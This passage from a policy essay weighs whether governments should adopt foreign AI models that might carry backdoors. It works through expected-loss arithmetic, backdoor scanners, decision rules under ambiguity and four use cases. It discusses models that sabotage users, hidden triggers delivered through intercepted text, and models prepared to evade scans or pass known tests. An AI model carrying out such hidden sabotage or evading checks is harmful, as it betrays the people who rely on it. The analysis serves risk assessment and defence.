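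The broader meaning describes a real danger. A developer that disapproved of a mission could train the next version of its model to refuse the work or do it badly. Anthropic would struggle to do this to a copy already running on an isolated network, because the Pentagon would have to install the altered version itself, so the concern is mostly about updates and hosted services. The public rulings describe no case in which Anthropic secretly altered Claude against the Pentagon.

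At the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested an even broader test. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks are true of Claude, but also of GPT, Grok, Qwen and every other large language model. If unpredictability were enough to justify the label, the Pentagon could apply it to any model, and it would not help identify the more dangerous ones.

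The Pentagon also kept using Claude on classified systems for months after calling it a significant risk. That makes sense if officials feared what Anthropic might do to future versions and an abrupt removal would have disrupted operations. It would be much harder to explain if they had thought the existing weights were sabotaged.

An official in another country would learn from the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic that the two had fallen out over terms of use, but almost nothing about whether Claude contained a backdoor. The DeepSeek order at least lists specific dangers, such as data stored on servers in China. A more useful label would state whether the government feared leaks, sabotage or loss of supply, and whether it had evidence or only a suspicion.

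Open weights would have avoided much of this dispute. If the Pentagon had been running gpt-oss, whose licence does not restrict military use, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copy or altered it. This is a good argument for a government having at least one capable open-weight model that it trusts, but not for choosing a Chinese one.

Under current American rules, a contractor's engineers may not use Claude on an Army contract because its American developer refused certain terms. But section 1532 lets them use Kimi K2.5, whose developer is subject to the Chinese government's authority, unless the Secretary has issued guidance against it.

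## When does the remaining doubt disqualify a model?

No model comes with proof that nothing is hidden in it, so a ministry has to decide how much doubt it can accept. That depends on what it would use the model for.

As a simple rule, a foreign model is worth adopting if its benefit over the next-best model is greater than the chance of serious harm multiplied by the loss. The break-even probability, where the two are equal, is the benefit divided by the loss. If the next-best model could cause the same harm, only the extra chance of harm from the foreign model counts.

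### A worked example

Suppose an army wants a model to plan truck repairs. A Chinese model would save it $2 million more than the best domestic one, but sabotage could waste parts and leave trucks idle at a cost of $20 million. The break-even probability is 10 percent, because above that the expected loss from sabotage exceeds the extra savings. A power company could save the same $2 million by letting the model control part of its grid, but sabotage there could cause a $2 billion blackout, so the break-even probability is only 0.1 percent. The figures are invented, and these probabilities hold only if a backdoor is the sole danger and any backdoor would cause the full loss.

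Before scanning a model, officials could reasonably estimate the chance of a backdoor at anywhere from 0.1 to 20 percent. If the model passes the better scanner from the earlier example, which catches 80 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models, the lowest estimate falls to about 0.02 percent and the highest to 5 percent.

| User | Benefit | Break-even probability | Expected loss at 0.02% | Expected loss at 5% |
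|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army (truck repairs) | $2 million | 10% | $4,000 | $1 million |
| Power company (grid control) | $2 million | 0.1% | $400,000 | $100 million |

The army should adopt the model whichever estimate is right. The power company should adopt it if the lowest estimate is right, but at the highest estimate its expected loss is 50 times the benefit.

A better scanner probably wouldn't reduce the doubt enough to justify adopting the model. To bring the highest estimate below 0.1 percent, the scanner would have to catch about 99.6 percent of backdoors, including any planted by a state that had prepared for the scan. Limiting the damage is more realistic. If safeguards kept the loss below $40 million, the company could adopt the model even at the highest estimate.

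The army's answer also depends on how many backdoors the scanner catches. If it caught only 10 percent of such backdoors because the developer had prepared the model to evade it, the highest estimate would still be 19 percent after a clean scan, and the expected loss would be nearly $4 million. The army would then need a safeguard too, such as having mechanics approve the repair plans.

Many backdoors would never cause the full loss, because nobody would use them or a safeguard would stop them. If only one in ten caused it, the chance of serious harm would be between 0.002 and 0.5 percent. That range still includes the power company's break-even probability.

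### When nobody knows the probability

People often treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people choose the urn with known contents when drawing a red ball wins a prize, and choose it again when drawing a black ball wins. No single estimate of the unknown mixture justifies both choices, because red and black cannot both have less than an even chance.

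Some economists regard this as a mistake. Others think it is reasonable to be wary of odds that nobody can estimate. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned that wariness into a rule called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker lists every probability that seems credible, calculates each option's average result under the probability least favourable to it, and chooses the option whose worst average is best. Under this rule the army adopts the model, because its worst average result from doing so is a gain of $1 million, while the power company keeps the domestic model because adopting could bring an average loss of $98 million.

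The power company would reach the same decision by averaging its advisers' estimates, which avoids the objection that the most alarmed adviser always wins. Suppose nine out of ten equally credible advisers put the chance of a backdoor at 0.1 percent and the tenth puts it at 20 percent. The average is about 2.1 percent, which a clean scan reduces to about 0.45 percent. The expected loss is then roughly $9 million, still more than four times the benefit. The company should adopt the model only if it thinks the alarmed adviser has less than about a 2 percent chance of being right.

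Because the stakes are so high, the decision depends mostly on whether the high estimate is credible. Officials should therefore ask advisers to explain their estimates. An adviser who puts the chance of a backdoor at 20 percent should be able to explain why a state would have chosen this model and how the backdoor would have survived training, while one who puts it at 0.1 percent should explain why a state able to plant a backdoor would have chosen not to.

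### What the simple sum leaves out

The power company should use the cost of a blackout on the worst day, perhaps during an ice storm or on the first night of a war, because an attacker would pick such a day. Estimating the loss from past blackouts works for accidents, which happen on good days and bad ones.

Attackers can choose when and where to use a backdoor, which also protects less important users. Each use risks exposing the backdoor, and a foreign state is very unlikely to risk a valuable one to delay truck repairs in peacetime. A museum could therefore run the same backdoored model for years without harm.

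The sum also treats each user separately, although one flaw could affect all of them at once. Suppose 50 power companies each face a 1 percent chance of a $100 million failure. If they run different models with unrelated faults, the chance that five or more fail is about 1 in 7,000. If they all run the same weights, the chance that all 50 fail together is 1 percent. The average loss is the same either way, but a joint failure would be far worse than 50 separate ones, because no company would have spare crews or transformers to lend. A company deciding alone has little reason to count that extra harm, which is a good argument for letting a regulator set the limit.

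Some losses are also irreversible. A company that declines a model this year can adopt it next year if better evidence appears, but nobody can undo the leak of a secret or the death of a repair worker. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has value in itself when one option is irreversible and people expect to learn more. Waiting is worth less to an army already at war, because going without the model may also cause irreversible losses.

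Finally, even a small chance of harm can rule out a model when a substitute costs little more. At early 2026 prices, the grid operator in the earlier example would save about $4,800 a year by summarising its fault reports with Kimi instead of Claude. If a missed fault could cost $20 million, the break-even probability is about 0.024 percent a year, barely above the most optimistic estimate in the worked example.

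### Precaution and its limits

The precautionary principle comes mainly from environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, this version lets a ministry exclude a model before anyone has found a backdoor. Under stronger versions, anyone who wants to use something new must first show that it is safe.

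The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because inaction has risks too. For example, a power company cannot rule out a backdoor in either a Chinese or an American model, but if it uses no AI at all, it may be slower to notice an intruder in its network.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) draws on John Rawls to propose a narrower principle. Under it, people should focus on the worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, the outcome would be unacceptable, and they care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk. The danger must also be realistic.

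A Chinese model that controls a grid meets these conditions if a trusted model could do the job nearly as well. The truck-repair model does not, because the army could tolerate the loss. The conditions may also not be met for a small country at war that has no trusted supplier, because it might gain so much from a capable foreign model that accepting the danger would be reasonable.

### Exclusion by origin

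Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants to exclude models by country. In the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he welcomed the DeepSeek order and called for Congress to pass his No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep every foreign adversary's models off federal systems. According to Smalley, the November report from Moolenaar's committee and the Homeland Security Committee proposes barring Chinese models from federal contract work as well.

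The best argument for this position is that officials can establish where a developer is based but not what its weights will do. The US government also has good domestic models, so it loses little by refusing the whole group. And a government that waits for proof may act too late. The House Homeland Security Committee cites the example of the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies had widely adopted its products before Washington restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

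The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, also sees benefits in keeping adversaries' models off federal systems, but its *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025) acknowledges difficulties. It says cuts to the civil service had left a "severe shortage" of people with the expertise to identify risky systems or review requests for waivers. Officials at several agencies had also reported that waiting for waivers from the ban on Chinese drones delayed their research and operations.

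Excluding models by origin ignores the difference between a model that translates newspapers and one that controls a power station. It is also harder to justify for a country without a good domestic model, because that country loses much more by refusing a foreign one.

### Standards graded by use

Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser, rejects both a general ban and unrestricted use. He considers some of the bans on government use a sensible first step, but argues that each addresses only part of the problem. Leaks, poisoned weights and criminal misuse need different remedies, and tampering is not limited to Chinese developers. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. That count provides little evidence about trained backdoors, but it is a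 reason to check models from every country.

Fedasiuk would make AI services disclose where they process data, and make models on American cloud platforms reach minimum scores on safety tests. A stricter rule would bar federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information from using models that process data on servers located in adversary countries or accessible from them.

This approach allows strict rules where the danger is greatest without forbidding harmless uses. But Fedasiuk's stricter rule depends on where the data goes, so a missile manufacturer could still run Kimi on its own computers. His minimum scores come from jailbreak tests, which reveal little about whether a model would sabotage its user. It would be better to require stronger evidence when the possible loss is greater, as safety engineers do with integrity levels.

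### Exclusion only after proof of harm

China's government objected to the DeepSeek order on 20 October 2026. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposes "overstretching" national security and politicising technology and trade (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). DeepSeek did not immediately comment. The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory, said security was a pretext, and threatened to respond to any action that substantially harmed China's interests (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

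Neither ministry said what evidence would justify a ban. But calling security a pretext suggests that Washington should have shown actual harm, and there is a serious argument for that standard. Nobody has published evidence of a deliberate backdoor in any Chinese model. A government that may exclude a company for what it might do can exclude almost any foreign company, and other governments can do the same to American ones.

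Zhang, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also argues from wide use, citing CNBC's finding that Chinese models had made up more than 30 percent of American companies' use of OpenRouter every week since early February, with a peak of 46 percent. OpenRouter offers developers many competing models and may attract those most sensitive to price, so its figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of all American use. Wide use is also only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor meant for a defence ministry.

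The article also quotes a telecommunications analyst, Ma Jihua, who expects the order to raise AI costs substantially for agencies and their contractors. Ma gives no figures, and agencies can still use other cheap models. Global Times compares the ban to restrictions on foreign robots. The American chipmaker Intel sought an exception from those restrictions because replacing its machines would take years. Replacing a model usually takes months, and several American companies sell alternatives.

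China does not follow this standard itself, as its restrictions on Micron's chips showed.

Defenders of open models, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Uren, have argued more narrowly for keeping downloadable models available. A government could accept their argument and still keep Chinese models out of its weapons.

### Burden of proof and enforcement

The three approaches differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under exclusion by origin, users may not adopt the model. Moolenaar's bill would let a developer get off the list by showing that no adversary controls the developer, but a company based in China could hardly do so. If exclusion requires proof of harm, users may adopt the model, even though a well-hidden backdoor may leave no proof until someone uses it. Under standards graded by use, the user must justify adopting the model, with stronger evidence as the possible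 loss grows.

Courts require proof before they punish people because a wrong conviction is a serious injustice. A ministry that declines to use a model isn't punishing anyone, so it doesn't have to presume that the supplier is innocent. An order that stops other customers from dealing with the supplier is closer to a punishment and should require more evidence.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government has met any standard of proof. Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reports that when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis in 2025, the published order referred to a notice sent to the company instead of stating the reasons. An ally deciding whether to copy the order could not tell from it whether American officials had found a flaw or only suspected one.

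Fedasiuk argues that a general ban would be unenforceable because dozens of sites offer DeepSeek and Qwen for download. Evidence from the companies that the House committees investigated supports this. According to IANS, DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It had paid none of the developers, so a search for payments to them would not have revealed that it used the models.

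Governments can enforce rules on their own contractors much more easily. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) predicts that defence contractors will have to certify that they comply with section 1532. A company that knowingly falsely certifies compliance risks liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government. That risk gives contractors a strong reason to check their software even if officials never inspect it.

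Graded standards need the most experts, because someone has to judge each use. The shortage that FDD described would therefore affect them even more than it would affect a ban. A regulator could reduce the work by sorting common uses into a few classes in advance and examining only unusual cases individually.

### Derivatives and developers' incentives

A ban by origin can easily cover too much or too little. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, interprets the DHS order as covering any technology built using DeepSeek's models. If that is right, the order could cover ordinary programs that contain none of DeepSeek's weights. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, warns that such third-party products will be hard to track. Section 1532 may cover too little, because another company's derivative might not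 count as a "successor".

Fedasiuk objects that a broad ban would cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection to Chinese intelligence. That would be unfair to those developers, but they could still pass on a backdoor without knowing it. Users with a lot to lose therefore need to know which weights a product contains, whatever its maker's intentions.

If agencies can exclude a model only with proof of harm, a backdoor found in Qwen would justify removing its derivatives as well. But to identify those derivatives, agencies would have to record which model each of their models was built from before they had any such proof.

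Excluding models by origin also gives Chinese developers little reason to publish training data or fix security flaws, since neither would get their models into American agencies, while hiding a model's origin might. A rule that requires proof of harm before excluding a model rewards developers for publishing as little as possible, because evidence of tampering is harder to find without the data. Under graded standards, a Chinese developer could get its model approved for more uses by releasing its data and letting outsiders repeat the training. Those standards would have to reward checkable evidence rather than high test scores, because a developer can train a model to pass known tests.

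Grading by use therefore seems the best of the three approaches, provided that officials treat a model's origin as evidence about the chance of sabotage. Where the possible losses are very large and a trusted substitute exists, grading by use will usually lead to the same result as a ban by origin.

### Verdicts on four uses

The verdicts below assume that the user has good reason to distrust the model's country of origin and that a trusted substitute exists. They would apply equally to a French agency worried about a model from somewhere other than China.

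| Use | Verdict | Do current US rules agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating public text offline | Accept with spot checks | Mostly, but they bar DeepSeek from federal systems |
| Writing code for a weapon | Refuse | Only for DeepSeek and its affiliates, unless the Pentagon has issued guidance |
| Analysing secret intelligence | Refuse, except as an extra reader | Only for DeepSeek |
| Controlling a power grid | Refuse | Voluntary guidance mostly agrees, but no federal rule forbids it |

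Suppose a defence ministry wants to translate foreign newspapers and technical journals on an isolated computer. The text is public, so there is almost nothing to leak, and a downloaded copy will keep working if the developer withdraws support. If the foreign model saves $100,000 more than the next-best one, and a misleading translation could cost $500,000, the break-even probability is 20 percent. That is slightly above the highest estimate in the worked example, even with the scanner that catches only 10 percent of backdoors.

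The ministry should still have a second model from another country translate a sample, and ask a linguist to settle any important differences. A linguist should also check articles on subjects that the developer's government censors, such as Taiwan. If commanders started to rely on the translations to decide whether an attack was coming, the possible loss would be far greater and the verdict would change.

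The exemptions for local models in the Czech Republic, South Australia and Victoria come close to this conclusion. American rules mostly allow this use too, but agencies may not run DeepSeek, even offline, without special permission.

### Coding for a weapons contractor

An engineer who uses a foreign model to write missile software takes a much greater risk. Any flaw the model introduced would be in every missile, might stay there for decades, and could look like an ordinary mistake. If the model saves $500,000 and a hidden flaw could cost $1 billion to repair across the whole stock, the expected loss exceeds the saving once the probability of such a flaw passes 0.05 percent. The highest estimate of that probability after a good scan is 5 percent, which is 100 times the break-even level.

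Code review and testing reduce the danger, since engineers can read the finished code even though they cannot read the model's weights. But reviewers miss subtle flaws, and Booz Allen's unexplained result for Qwen3-Coder is another reason for caution. The Pentagon has excluded Claude, but contractors can still use other American models. Contractors should not use foreign-origin models, or derivatives such as Composer 2, to write or review code that goes into the weapon.

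Section 1532 leads to the same verdict for DeepSeek and High Flyer. Freshfields and the website Legis1 describe a broader ban on Chinese AI than the text in AGORA does. A contractor who followed the broader reading would be stricter than the law requires but make the right decision for weapon code.

### Intelligence analysis

An intelligence agency could run a foreign model on an isolated network to summarise secret reports and flag the most important ones. Isolation would keep the reports from leaving the network, but the model would still process text that an adversary can influence. If the agency collects Chinese government messages, for example, Chinese officials could deliver a trigger by putting the right phrase in a message they expect the agency to intercept.

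Analysts might never notice that a model's summary left out a warning unless someone read the original, whereas a coding error can make a program crash. Such an omission could hide preparations for an invasion, and the resulting loss cannot be measured well in money.

Domestic models can fail here too. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* warns that models struggle with context and nuance, particularly in languages other than English, which could lead agencies to treat harmless people as threats and overlook real ones. Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate their AI's performance. These evaluations should catch common language errors in any model, but they are unlikely to find a trigger that an adversary plans to activate only in a crisis.

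Agencies should therefore not let a distrusted model decide which reports analysts see. They could use it to suggest additional reports after analysts and a trusted model have made their own selection. If the model cannot remove anything from that selection, the worst it can do is waste time or promote a misleading report, and analysts can check each suggestion. Agencies also have good reason to study foreign models in a laboratory, partly to learn what rival governments' staff may be using.

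The law matches this verdict only for DeepSeek, which section 6604 tells intelligence agencies to remove.

### Grid control

A model that sets breaker positions could cause a blackout costing billions of dollars, and every company using the same weights could lose power on the same day. An interlock would reduce that danger but not remove it. Power companies should refuse foreign-origin models for this job. They also shouldn't let a domestic language model set breaker positions without human approval, because ordinary errors could do similar damage.

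The international guidance led by CISA mostly agrees. It also warns that models of the physical process can drift, or gradually stop matching the plant, and that AI may bypass safety procedures, both of which can happen without sabotage.

The grid operator's log model can pass if other checks limit the damage it could cause. Suppose a separate program searches the original reports for serious alarms and engineers still inspect the breakers on schedule, so a missed fault would cost only $50,000. With a saving of $4,800, the break-even probability rises from 0.024 percent to almost 10 percent. That is above the highest estimate after a good scan, although the operator might reasonably decide that saving $4,800 doesn't justify running the scan.

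The electricity supply-chain standard leaves the choice of model to the operator, and the stricter version due in 2027 will probably do the same.
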